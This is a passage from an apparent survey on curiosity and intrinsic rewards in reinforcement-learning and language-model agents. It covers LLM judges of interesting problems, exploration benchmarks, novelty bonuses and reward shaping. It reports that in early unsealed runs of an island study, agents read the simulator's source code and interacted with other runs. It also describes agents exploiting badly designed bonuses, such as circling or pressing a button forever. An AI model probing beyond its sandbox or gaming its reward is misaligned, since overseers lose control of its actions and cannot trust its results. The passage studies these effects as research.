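*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and language models' ratings of mathematics problems. Each of 63 people recruited online rated ten problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty, after thinking about each problem for at least a minute. The 18 problems came mostly from American school competitions or were altered versions of competition problems. Twelve language models rated the same problems, 20 times each.

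The models' average ratings agreed fairly well with people's, accounting for 48% to 78% of the variation across problems, depending on the model. Average ratings from one half of the people accounted for 72% of the variation in the other half's, so the best models predicted people's ratings about as well as people predicted one another's. These figures are imprecise because there were only 18 problems. One of them, "What is 28 + 13?", was deliberately dull, so agreement on it was easy.

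The spread of opinion matched much less well. If half of a group rates a problem 20 and the other half rates it 80, a model that always answers 50 has the right average but matches nobody's rating. Mishra and colleagues measured this mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points by which ratings would have to move to turn one set into the other. In this example it is 30. In the study, it was 9.5 between two halves of the human group, 12.4 for the closest model (Mistral 7B) and between 15.6 and 21.9 for the other eleven.

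Mistral 7B was one of the smaller models in the study, while the widely used GPT-5 and o3 were among the furthest from human judgments. On this measure, more capable models did not match human taste better, although Zhang and colleagues had expected OMNI to improve as language models do. Mishra and colleagues got closer by pooling the answers of several models. The best combination had a distance of about 9, as close as people were to one another, and the distance was similar on problems they had not used to choose the combination.

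Models' ratings of interest also seemed to measure something different from people's. Difficulty ratings accounted for less than half of the variation in the average person's interest ratings, but for 90% or more in those of the reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. An agent with such a judge might end up practising tasks that are merely hard.

The researchers then had three models write competition problems, removed the faulty ones, and asked 30 new people to rate the rest. The average ratings were around 60 out of 100, so models can write problems that people find interesting. But the models were poor at predicting which of these problems people would prefer. The best model's correlation with people's ratings was 0.34, which accounts for about 11% of the variation and could be due to chance. OMNI-EPIC's judge also assesses tasks written by a language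 model, so this weaker correlation may be the more relevant one.

A judge may also approve too much. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025) asked people and GPT-4o whether particular images were interesting. Their answers generally matched, but mostly because both answered yes for almost every image. Such a yes-or-no question filters out very little. In the OMNI-EPIC run above, the judge rejected only 1 of 23 tasks, although the generator had already been told to propose interesting ones.

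### Choosing what to learn

Molinaro and colleagues studied how language models decide what to work on next, rather than how they rate problems. They compared the choices of five models with those of 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each turn, the player picked one of six potions as a goal and then tried a sequence of two or four ingredients. The recipes were hidden, and some were building blocks for others. After a practice stage, players had 144 turns on which they could choose any potion. A surprise test then covered all six potions and two new ones whose recipes players could work out from the others. People earned no extra money or course credit for learning a recipe, so their motivation was largely intrinsic. Each model played 50 times.

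People spread their turns almost evenly over the six potions, learned the recipes gradually, and often went back through them in a cycle as if rehearsing. They brewed the potion they had chosen correctly on 40% of the free turns and scored 64% on the test of all six. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the free turns but worse on the test, because they tended to find a recipe that worked and repeat it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed poorly throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro was closest to people in its choice of goals and had a near-perfect test score, but its 50 games varied much less than people's did. Even Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments to imitate people, matched their choices poorly.

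Three of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, also preferred whichever potion came first on the list, a bias that people didn't share. In a system like OMNI, such a bias could let the order of the list influence what an agent learns.

Asking models to reason step by step or act as human participants changed little overall. The main differences remained when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or nonsense words, and when a newer model, GPT-5.4, played on the same kind of screen as people.

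The models in the experiment chose their own goals, whereas OMNI's judge advises another learner and is instructed to seek as many different skills as possible. A model that repeats one potion when left alone may still give varied advice when told to. Molinaro and colleagues also note that human choices are not always the best to copy. But their results undermine the assumption that a language model reproduces human goal-setting by default.

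Lu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, asked people and GPT-4o to make up tasks and reached a similar conclusion. GPT-4o's tasks were markedly less social and less physical than people's and leaned towards abstract themes, yet raters found them more fun and more novel. High ratings therefore don't show that a model makes up the kinds of tasks people would. The difference matters most for robots, which need to learn physical skills.

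### What makes a theorem interesting

Another worry is that a model might recall which results became famous instead of recognising what makes them good. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tested this using choices mathematicians have already made, mainly in Mathlib, a large library of theorems with computer-checked proofs. Its contributors mark some theorems as the main results of their files, others appear on curated lists such as one of 100 famous theorems, and others have names.

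The judge, a language model with 32 billion parameters, rated how significant working mathematicians would find each theorem. Gangloff compared it with a simple formula that combines measurable features, including the lengths of the statement and the proof and the number of earlier results the proof uses. He fitted the formula's weights to mathematicians' choices, while the judge had no such training. Each score is the probability that a method ranks a theorem that mathematicians singled out higher than an ordinary one from the same field, so 0.5 is chance.

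| Method | Main results of a file | On a curated list | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Both combined | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

When the language model could also see the proof, it matched the formula on main results and named theorems, and beat it on the curated lists. Gangloff attributes that lead to the model's knowledge of which results people teach, survey and list as landmarks.

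Gangloff then looked for signs that the judge was remembering particular papers. He tested how well it could pick out the theorems that authors had stated in their introductions, using 1,418 papers posted after the models were released. It did slightly better on these than on papers from 2010 to 2018, so memory of the papers can't explain its success. Gangloff thinks the difference arose because the older files were less complete. The canon can still influence the judge, because a model can recognise that a new theorem is about the sort of thing mathematicians already prize. That could help an agent meant to contribute to an established field but hinder one meant to open a new field.

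The judge was weak at telling close variants apart. Gangloff had a language model write duller versions of 1,467 theorems, for example by weakening them or restricting them to a special case. With the trivial versions removed, the judge ranked the original theorem first 45% of the time, against 26% for guessing. Open-ended learning systems face a related problem when they decide whether one more variation on a task is worth practising, though Gangloff's judge had to pick the best variant, not decide whether a variant adds anything. On definitions, the judge scored 0.549, barely above chance.

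These results partly support OMNI's premise. Even without special training, a language model's judgments reflect much of what mathematicians value. They also seem to reflect something common to the three kinds of choice, since a single set of feature weights preserved 91% to 99% of the formula's success on each. But the results weaken the claim that formulas can't judge what is interesting, because a formula with weights learned from people's choices did about as well as the language model. Gangloff did not test whether the formula would still work if an agent tried to exploit it.

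*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) defends a formal definition more directly. It treats interestingness as a forecast of how much compression progress something will lead to later. Schmidhuber's compression reward comes after the agent has made a discovery, so a forecast is closer to what an agent needs when it chooses its next task.

### What the designer controls

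A designer who uses a language model to judge what is interesting writes a prompt and chooses the model, and the criterion comes from the model's training text instead of a formula the designer wrote. The designer still decides how much influence the judge has, through numbers such as OMNI's 0.001, and still provides the list of possible tasks or the simulator in which the model can create them.

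Prompts work well for supplying facts, such as the note about synonyms in *Crafter*, but they seem much less able to change a model's taste. When Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o about the personal values and thinking styles that shape the tasks people come up with, the tasks it came up with still didn't follow the human patterns. In the potion game, the instruction to act as a human participant had little effect.

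Different models given the same prompt rate different things as interesting. A designer who replaces an old judge with a newer one therefore changes the agent's drive, even if the reward and the prompt stay the same. The new criterion is not written down anywhere, so the designer has to infer it from the new model's judgments.

To gain more control, Zhang and colleagues suggest training the judge further on people's ratings of its verdicts. They also suggest that feedback from people or another AI system could keep the judge from selecting dangerous tasks, but they didn't test either idea. To train on ratings, the designer would also have to decide whose to use. Mishra and colleagues raise this question for mathematics, where a teacher planning lessons and a researcher looking for new problems may want quite different judges.

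## Curiosity in language-model agents

A language model can also be the agent. It writes a command, and a program runs it and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model reads before writing the next command. The context window is the most text the model can read at once. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually stay fixed while it works. Most such agents have no intrinsic reward, so any exploring they do comes from their earlier training or their instructions.

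### Searching without a bonus

JafariRaviz and Rezaei led a test of whether models search widely enough when a better answer exists, which they describe in *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). The model had a fixed number of turns and an instruction to find the highest score it could in three tasks:

- **Hidden curve.** The model names a position between 0 and 10 and learns the height of the curve there. The curve has one narrow peak of height 20 and seven decoys no higher than 5.
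- **Tree.** The model uncovers the rewards of a tree's nodes one at a time, moving outwards from the root. Some branches pay well early and then level off, while others start low and end high.
- **Switches.** The model sets 15 true-or-false switches and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions the setting meets. Eighty of the conditions are copies of a single one, which depends on four switches.

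For comparison, the researchers wrote a short program for each task. The curve program spends 80% of its turns on points scattered over the whole range and the rest near the best point so far. The switch program tries random settings for half its turns. A random setting meets the copied condition one time in 16, so 24 random settings will include a successful one about 79% of the time. A model that changes only a few switches at a time gets no feedback that it is getting closer.

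The table gives average scores with 48 turns, where 1 is the best possible.

| Player | Hidden curve | Tree | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

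The simple programs beat all ten model settings in the study on every task. The models tended to settle near the first good result and gained little from extra turns. GPT-5's score on the curve fell from 0.85 with 36 turns to 0.72 with 48.

Splitting the 48 turns into four separate runs of 12 and keeping the best result raised GPT-5's score on the tree from 0.63 to 0.94. An ideal player would gain nothing from this, because it could ask all the same questions in one run. Replacing the history with six periodic summaries that listed unexplored gaps raised the score of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the curve from 0.33 to 0.62. Part of the failure therefore comes from how a model handles its own history, and a designer can reduce it without adding a curiosity drive.

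The researchers designed the tasks to trap players that commit early, and they wrote the programs knowing where the traps were. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and developers have since released much stronger models. The results show that some 2025 models explored too little, even when exploring more would have raised the score they were told to raise.

### The same answer ten times

Models also tend to repeat themselves when a request has many acceptable answers. In *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), 20 models answered 1,100 requests, such as "List a capital city in Africa", ten times each. A classifier grouped answers together if someone who had seen one would have no use for the others. Its output matched human judgments on 79% of test pairs.

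Smaller models tended to give more varied answers than larger ones from the same company. Among Google's Gemma 2 models, the smallest gave an average of 5.7 different answers out of ten, the middle one 3.3 and the largest 3.0. Meta's smallest Llama model gave 6.7 and its largest 3.2. GPT-4o was an exception, with slightly more varied answers than the smaller GPT-4o mini. On a score that counts only new answers and weights them by quality, however, the smallest Llama got 2.8 and the largest 3.4. All the models date from before the spring of 2025.

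Instructing models to give unique answers made little difference. Keeping the earlier answers in the context and asking for a different one did increase variety, and three leading models then gave about as much as a group of eight people. This matters for agents because separate copies of an agent can't see one another's attempts and may all try the same thing, while a single agent with a record of its attempts can avoid repeating them.

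### Thirty hours without a task

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave agents a place to explore but no task. Claude Opus 4.7, running in a coding assistant, controlled a body on a simulated island with hills, 12 cubes, a rock and a ring. It read text descriptions of the island and acted through commands such as "jump" and "throw". Thirteen copies ran for 30 hours each. Every hour, the program reset the island and cleared the conversation, and the agent kept only the files it had written.

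The agents built towers, climbed hills, made pictures with the cubes, improvised bowling and tested the island's physics. They started from identical conditions but spent their time differently. One drew a new figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions by reading its list of past figures and choosing one not on it. Similarly, the models in *NoveltyBench* varied their answers when they could see their earlier ones.

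Less capable Claude models showed fewer signs of play, such as self-made rules and make-believe. A language model rated episodes for these signs, and the totals for Opus 4.7 were about five times those for Haiku 4.5. More capable models can therefore act in more varied ways over many hours, even if larger models often give less varied answers to a single question.

The setup also pushed the agents towards exploring. A file in each agent's workspace contained the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." Whenever an agent stopped, an automatic message prompted it to carry on with whatever it wanted. Before the researchers added the hourly resets, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. In some early runs, which the researchers had not yet sealed off, agents read the simulator's source code or found other runs and began interacting with them.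 The researchers also ran five agents without the file, but they tested later skills only in agents that had it.

Those tests compared the 13 experienced agents with 13 that had empty notes. Each agent had an hour for each goal.

| Goal | Experienced agents | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Put objects on the highest hill | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
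| Throw a block onto that hill without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | About the same | About the same |

Both groups used the same model weights, so the difference had to come from the notes, and the researchers confirmed this by editing them. Throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes. When the researchers erased every mention of this from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two. Wrong notes could also hurt performance. One agent had noted that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted that note.

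Six agents found that a block thrown in mid-jump keeps some of the jump's speed and flies much higher. The researchers did not know about this rule, which the coding model that wrote the simulator had added without being asked.

The comparison shows that 30 hours of self-chosen activity taught the agents something useful about the island. Because the new agents had no experience there, the study can't show whether 30 hours of assigned practice or random movement would have taught them more.

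### Novelty bonuses in training

A designer can instead add a drive while training the model's weights. Developers often train models to reason by having them write several answers to each problem. A program marks each answer right (1) or wrong (0), and training makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely. If every answer to a hard problem is wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from it, like the maze agent that has never found the exit.

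Gao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Navigate the Unknown*, fill this gap with random network distillation (RND), the bonus for errors in copying a random network. In their method, IMAGINE, whose earlier name was i-MENTOR, the predictor f_P and the random network f_T both read the question q and the model's whole answer o. A wrong answer earns

r_intrinsic = ‖f_P(q, o) − f_T(q, o)‖² / σ

where σ is a running standard deviation of the error, which keeps the bonus at a steady scale. Right answers earn no bonus, so the bonus matters less as the model improves.

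The networks read whole answers because the usual approach, which treats the text after each added word fragment as a new state, makes long texts keep looking new. Five answers of 253 to 701 fragments would give the predictor 2,434 examples, including five texts of 100 fragments but only one of 600, so it would see short texts far more often.

The bonus also has to be added at the right step. Suppose one of four answers is right, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. One common algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives 1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If each wrong answer received a bonus of 1.5 before this step, the right answer would fall below the average, and training would make it less likely. IMAGINE adds the bonus afterwards, so the right answer keeps its 1.73 and the wrong ones rise to 0.92. Training then makes these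 wrong answers more likely too, and a bonus above 2.31 would favour a wrong answer over the right one.

Gao and colleagues tested IMAGINE on a model with about three billion parameters, using either GRPO or the older algorithm PPO. Each figure is the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five runs.

| Test | PPO | PPO with bonus | GRPO | GRPO with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 80.5 | 81.7 | 80.8 | 82.5 |
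| Countdown (reach a target number by arithmetic) | 55.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 71.3 |

The gains are roughly one to two times the standard deviation between runs. Gao and colleagues also report a 22% improvement on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. The two networks are tiny and add negligible training time, but the trained model writes longer answers, so using it takes more computation. The predictor also scores text rather than reasoning, so an old mistake worded unusually might earn a bonus.

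Other designers measure novelty by the model's own probabilities. *CDE* (2025), short for curiosity-driven exploration, gives a larger bonus to an answer that the model itself considered unlikely. An incoherent answer is also unlikely, so the method limits the bonus to

min(|r| / κ, α × B)

where r is the original reward, B is the surprise, α rescales it, and κ sets the cap. With κ = 5, an answer with a reward of 1 could earn a bonus of at most 0.2.

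INTUITOR does the reverse. Its only reward is an intrinsic one, which the model receives for being certain of its answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey that covers these methods, warns that most of them fix the size of the bonus in advance and that the chosen value may not suit other tasks or later stages of training. This is the familiar difficulty of choosing β.

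A few rewards depend on something outside the model's own text. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) describes a reward for asking questions that help a chatbot learn about the person it is talking to. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a penalty for any observation that adds nothing to what the agent knows about the state of its environment. These are closer to the maze agent's rewards because they depend on what the agent finds out.

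### Paying a model to pose problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a model on problems it writes for itself, and a program checks the answers by running code. The model earns a reward for writing a problem only if the problem is neither trivial nor impossible for it to solve.

A simple reward of this kind gives the proposer 1 − p, where p is the share of attempts that succeed, or 0 if no attempt succeeds. With eight attempts, the reward is 0 for a problem that the solver always gets right, 0.5 for one it gets right four times, and 0.875 for one it gets right once. The model picks the problems, but the designer wrote the rule that rewards them, so this drive comes from the designer like the others. The rule depends only on difficulty, but the checker also limits the subject by accepting only problems whose answers a program can test.

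The jungle planks in *Minecraft* showed that an agent can have a middling success rate without learning. Suppose a solver must give the last digit, from 0 to 7, of a number that takes thousands of steps of scrambling to compute. It can only guess, so it is right one time in eight. The proposer would receive an average reward of about 0.53, slightly more than for a problem that the solver gets right half the time. Training soon makes the second problem easy, but the solver can still only guess at the first, so the proposer keeps getting rewarded for it. A designer who uses this reward therefore needs a filter against such problems, or a reward for learning progress like the one that MAGELLAN estimates.

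### What counts as curiosity

The authors of several of these systems call them curious. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that most of them should not. Schmidhuber, whose work began this line of research, is one of the group. They find four ingredients in the earlier tradition:

- a component that predicts how the environment will respond to the agent
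- updates to that component from what the agent is observing now
- an intrinsic reward for its improvement
- actions chosen in view of that reward

For language-model agents, they add that the improvement must last beyond the context window. They call an agent "open-ended" only if it also chooses for itself what to investigate.

One example is an agent that studies a new material. It could propose varied hypotheses, test them in any order and add the failures to its context. A curious agent would instead keep rival hypotheses, predict what each experiment would show if each hypothesis were true, run the experiment that best distinguishes between them, and use the result in later steps.

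*CDE* fails this standard because its bonus depends on how the model rates its own writing, which provides no information about the world. IMAGINE fails for the same reason. Voyager, a *Minecraft* agent that saves programs it writes as reusable skills, learns from its surroundings, but no part of it scores its predictions, so it can't choose actions to improve them. The AI Scientist lacks the open-ended kind of curiosity because people set the problem it works on.

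Amayuelas and colleagues find systems that come close to meeting the definition. WorldLLM keeps written hypotheses about its environment, revises them after each round of observations and seeks out what they fail to predict. It meets every condition except open-endedness. Its most successful reward was prediction error, while a version that rewarded learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate. The definition therefore allows a reward for surprise, which can grow large without the agent improving.

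One objection is that a model already learns within its context, since its predictions improve as observations accumulate even though its weights don't change. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this learning might supply the predictor and the updates. But they point out that the model doesn't choose its actions to improve those predictions, and loses the improvement when the observations drop out of the context.

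Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, examined whether learning in context could at least supply the reward. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict sequences from many related environments, and then froze it. A separate policy chose what to observe. Its reward for observation t compares how well the frozen model predicts everything that follows with and without that observation:

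r_t = Σ [log ρ(s_t′ | history) − log ρ(s_t′ | history without s_t)]

The sum runs over all later observations s_t′, and ρ is the probability the frozen model assigns to them. Static gives no reward on average, because seeing one random picture doesn't help the model predict the next.

They prove that no reward of this type, built from a finite number of the frozen model's predictions, equals the true information gain in every environment. In the maze, knowing its current cell helps an agent predict the next one even if it already knows the whole layout, so the agent is rewarded for knowing where it is as well as for learning. This extra reward disappears when the result of an action doesn't depend on the current state, as in a series of independent experiments. In that case, the reward approaches the true information gain as the sequence gets longer.

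The results of three such tests fit the theory. The policies had to map an unknown function, break codes in the game Mastermind and work out the rules of simulated potions. When some observations were noisy, a policy rewarded for surprise did worse than random choice in all three tests. Policies trained on the new reward still did well, and on the unknown function they matched a policy trained directly on the measure of success. The policies were small transformers trained for each environment. Elmoznino and colleagues caution that large general-purpose models are often poorly calibrated, so their predictions may be a worse basis for such a reward.

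Amayuelas and colleagues cite this result as a step towards agents that choose actions for what they will learn from them. Their remaining objection is that the learning doesn't outlast the context. Lasting learning is not among the four ingredients they took from the tradition. Older agents met this condition automatically because they stored what they learned in their weights. Someone who rejects the condition can call an agent with a long context curious and still agree with Amayuelas and colleagues about how the agent works.

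Amayuelas and colleagues propose a test of whether an agent chooses actions for what it will learn from them. The tester offers actions that are about equally useful for the task and checks whether the agent prefers the more informative ones, and whether that preference disappears without the intrinsic signal. To test whether learning lasts, the tester clears the context and compares an agent that keeps its stored notes with one that loses them.

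The island study comes close to the second test, because agents with notes outperformed agents without them. However, it measured skill rather than the accuracy of predictions, and it did not test whether the agents chose their experiments for what they would learn. Nobody can tell how systems like these work from their design alone. Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that curiosity "has not been demonstrated" in them, so the agents may still have it.

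## How much a drive decides what an agent learns

A drive can affect the experience an agent gathers, the skills it learns, and its final behaviour on the task. It can strongly affect one of these and barely affect another. For example, a maze agent with a novelty bonus visits cells it would otherwise have missed, but it may still take the same route to the exit as an agent without the bonus. Final behaviour is the best understood of the three, because researchers can prove that certain bonuses leave the best policy unchanged. Most of what is known about the other two comes from experiments.

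### A bonus that changes the best behaviour

Suppose that a maze agent is next to the exit. Leaving earns 1 and ends the episode, meaning one attempt at the task. Within reach there is also a button that shows a new random picture at every press. The agent has a surprise bonus, which never fades here because nobody can predict the pictures, so each press earns β. With a discount factor of 0.99, pressing for ever is worth

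β + 0.99β + 0.99²β + … = β / (1 − 0.99) = 100β

If β is above 0.01, this is more than the 1 for leaving, and the best policy is to press the button for ever.

The threshold depends on the maze and the discount factor, so a designer who doesn't know the maze can't tell in advance which values of β are safe. If the exit reward arrives only after 50 other moves, it is worth about 0.61 at the start, and any β above about 0.006 keeps the agent at the button. With a discount factor of 0.999, pressing forever is worth 1,000β, so the threshold falls to 0.001 even when the agent is next to the exit.

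A weight below the threshold can still keep an agent from learning the best policy. With β = 0.005, the best policy for the agent next to the exit is to leave. But an agent that has never found the exit has received reward only from pressing the button, so it may keep pressing and never learn to leave.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Badly chosen reward hints cause the same trouble. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a bicycle-riding agent that was rewarded for moving towards a goal. It learned to ride in small circles, because it collected the reward each time it came closer and lost nothing when it moved away.

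In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to add a bonus without this risk. The designer gives every state s a fixed number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential at each move:

r_intrinsic = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Over N moves, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

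The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and later terms cancel in the same way, so only the first and last terms remain. In a task without an end, the last term goes to zero because γᴺ does. In a task that ends, it is zero because the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. The total is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy receives the same total bonus, so the policy that was best without the bonus is still best with it.

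If the button has a potential of 1 and every other place has 0, the agent earns 0.99 for going to the button, then loses 0.01 for every step it stays there. If it stays forever, the losses add up to 0.99 when discounted to the start. If it leaves on its next move, it loses 1, which is also worth 0.99 at the start. The bonus attracts the agent to the button, but the agent can't profit from staying there or from going back and forth.

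The theorem guarantees that the potentials don't change which policy is best, but they may not speed up learning. Ng and colleagues suggested setting each state's potential to the return that the best policy would earn from there, which sped up learning in their grid world. Designers rarely know these returns and have to estimate them, for example from the distance to the exit.

### Paying curiosity bonuses back

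Ordinary curiosity bonuses aren't potential-based. A potential is fixed for each state, but a novelty bonus depends on the agent's history, so the same cell might earn 1 on the first visit and 0 on the second. Most curiosity bonuses are also never negative, so no later bonus cancels the earlier ones.

Forbes and colleagues cancel the bonuses by subtracting them all on the last step of the episode, scaling up each deduction to make up for discounting. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.05 on the first of 100 steps leads to a deduction of 0.05 / 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.135, on the last. At any step, the deduction for bonuses already collected is fixed, and any further bonus will lead to a deduction of equal discounted value, so no choice of action raises the total value of the bonuses after deductions. The proof assumes that a bonus doesn't depend on what the agent does later, which holds for ICM and RND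 but generally not for empowerment.

If the agent accounted for the deduction from the start, the bonus would have no effect. The bonus works because the deduction comes so late that the agent takes a long time to connect it with the bonuses, and it explores in the meantime. Such a drive influences the agent's experience for a while but, in theory, does not change its final behaviour.

One large deduction at the end can teach the agent that the last part of the task is bad, even when the goal is there. Forbes and colleagues therefore tried subtracting the average bonus from each bonus, so that the final deduction is about zero on average. They also tried taking back each bonus after 1 or 10 steps.

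They tested these versions in DoorKey, the task with the key and the locked door, where episodes last at most 640 steps. The bonus was β/n for the nth visit to a square within an episode. Because the count restarts each episode, the bonus doesn't fade over training. If an agent on its nth visit to a square one step from the goal waits a step, it loses 1 − γ in discounted reward and gains a bonus of β/(n + 1). With β = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, it loses 0.01 and gains at most 0.0025, so waiting always lowers its return. With β = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, it loses 0.005, and waiting increases its return until it has spent four steps on the square.

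The table shows how many steps the trained agent took per episode in these two settings, and how many million training steps it needed to converge.

| Reward | Steps, β = 0.005 | Training | Steps, β = 0.025 | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 35.9 | 2.95 | 634.8 | never learned |
| Plain bonus | 37.3 | 1.46 | 62.0 | 6.07 |
| Taken back at the end | 37.1 | 2.29 | 634.7 | never learned |
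| Taken back at the end, average subtracted | 36.4 | 1.67 | 51.2 | 1.26 |
| Taken back after 10 steps | 37.4 | 1.01 | 37.6 | 1.18 |

The plain bonus did almost no harm where the agent never gained by waiting. In the other setting the agent needed some bonus to learn the task, but it took about 24 more steps with the plain one than with the best converted version. The theorem concerns which policy is best, and a learner may not find that policy in the time it has. The shortest route was the best policy under two of the converted versions, but the agent never learned the task with one of them when the bonus was larger, and with the other it still took 51 steps after 10 million steps of training. The results appear to come from one training run per setting, with 16 copies of the game in parallel, so small differences between versions mean little.

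In a second test, a simple learner did better with no added drive. It had to walk along a cliff edge to a goal, and without a bonus it found the shortest route within about 500 episodes. With a plain RND bonus, it needed about 4,000 episodes to earn similar rewards and settled on a slightly longer route.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object to taking back the whole bonus at the end of an episode, because what an agent has learned keeps its value afterwards. They keep the form γΦ(next) − Φ(now), but let the potential depend on the agent's whole history, so it can measure how much the agent has learned. They prove that if this potential has an upper limit and never falls, the policy that is best with the bonus eventually becomes almost as good at the task as the best policy without it. Within an episode, the bonuses cancel except for the potential at the end. Since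 the potential never falls and has an upper limit, its remaining rises must become tiny, and so must any advantage a policy could gain from the bonus. The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes.

The simplest test has 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried. With γ = 0.9, an agent that has tried k levers gets a bonus of 0.9 − 0.1k for trying a new one and −0.1k for repeating an old one, so the bonus is always 0.9 higher for a new lever. Once the agent has tried all 100, the bonus is −10 for every lever and no longer affects the choice. Agents with this bonus tried more levers than agents without it and then settled on the right one. Agents with a bonus for varied choices kept switching between the right lever and others.

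Their other test for ordinary agents is Mountain Car, the task of getting a car out of a valley. The car loses 1 per step, and an episode ends after 200 steps or when it reaches the flag. Lidayan and colleagues compared three bonuses:

- A plain bonus for distance from the bottom of the valley got the car further uphill early in training, but later the agent learned to avoid the flag, because reaching it would end the payments.
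- Using the current distance as a potential removed this incentive but didn't help the agent learn, possibly because it penalised the car for rolling back, which it has to do to gain speed.
- Using the greatest distance so far as the potential helped the agent reach the flag sooner, and it didn't learn to avoid it.

The last version succeeded because the researchers understood the problem well enough to choose a suitable measure. They also propose a rewritten curiosity bonus, part of which rewards the best accuracy the world model has achieved so far on a fixed set of examples. Static can't keep raising that accuracy, so the agent has no lasting reason to watch static. They support this with a numerical demonstration, but used the simpler potentials in the training experiments.

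### Changing the weight during training

A cruder way to protect the final behaviour is to reduce the weight β until the problem disappears. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead presents a method that adjusts β automatically, because the right balance may differ even from one state to another. An earlier method by Chen and colleagues raises the weight in tasks that need exploration and lowers it in others. Forbes and colleagues note that Chen's method needs an extra network and more settings, and doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

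If the weight falls all the way to zero, the best policy at the end of training is the original one, but the agent has to do without the bonus for part of its training. The weight can also rise before it falls. *ICPO* (2025) describes a schedule for language models with an intrinsic reward based on how likely the model considered its own answers. The weight rises over the first 40% of training and then falls steadily. The reasoning is that early on it is hard to tell whether an unlikely answer is worth learning, and that late in training the unlikely answers that remain may be mostly noise. The schedules that evolution found for agents with keys and doors also varied the weights over time, but with little benefit.

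A drive can still affect an agent's network after a designer switches it off, because the agent starts the next stage of training with the habits it has learned.

### What different bonuses lead agents to do

In *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025) trained agents with four bonuses in small grid worlds and recorded both where the agents went and how well they performed. The bonuses were the 1/√N count bonus, ICM, DIAYN and a maximum-entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choice of actions random.

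Each agent trained for 40 million steps. The DIAYN agent trained on the DIAYN bonus alone for the first 25 million, then on the task reward alone. One of the worlds was an empty room with the goal in the corner opposite the start. The skills the agent had learned from DIAYN made this simple task harder. An agent without a bonus first reached the goal after about 15,000 steps, while the DIAYN agent took about a million steps of task training on average, though this varied hugely between runs.

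The count bonus spread the agent's visits most evenly over the grid and led to the fastest learning in every world. ICM also covered the grid well, but more slowly. The maximum-entropy agents sometimes got stuck in one region or kept exploring unnecessarily, and in some runs they failed. DIAYN agents tended to stay in corners and other places that are easy to tell apart, because they are rewarded for reaching such places.

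The same drive also failed in one world and did well in another. In DoorKey, where the agent has to do things in a fixed order, DIAYN never reached the goal during its 25 million steps alone, but in a maze of four similar rooms it reached the goal before any other method. Kayal and colleagues suggest that skills learned in one room may work in the next.

A bonus can also lead an agent to a reward without ensuring that the agent learns to reach it again. In DoorKey, the maximum-entropy agent reached the goal for the first time sooner than the ICM agent did, but took longer to reach it a third time.

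When the agents saw the grid as an image instead of a short list of codes, the ranking changed. The count bonus, now applied to a compressed version of the image, did poorly in most worlds, and the maximum-entropy bonus held up better because it doesn't depend on recognising states. But Kayal and colleagues kept the bonus weights they had chosen for the codes (from 0.0005 for maximum entropy to 0.05 for ICM), and new weights might have narrowed the gap. They tested only one method for each type of bonus and one family of small grids, and they caution that a bonus's effect depends closely on the environment.

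### Writing a drive in words

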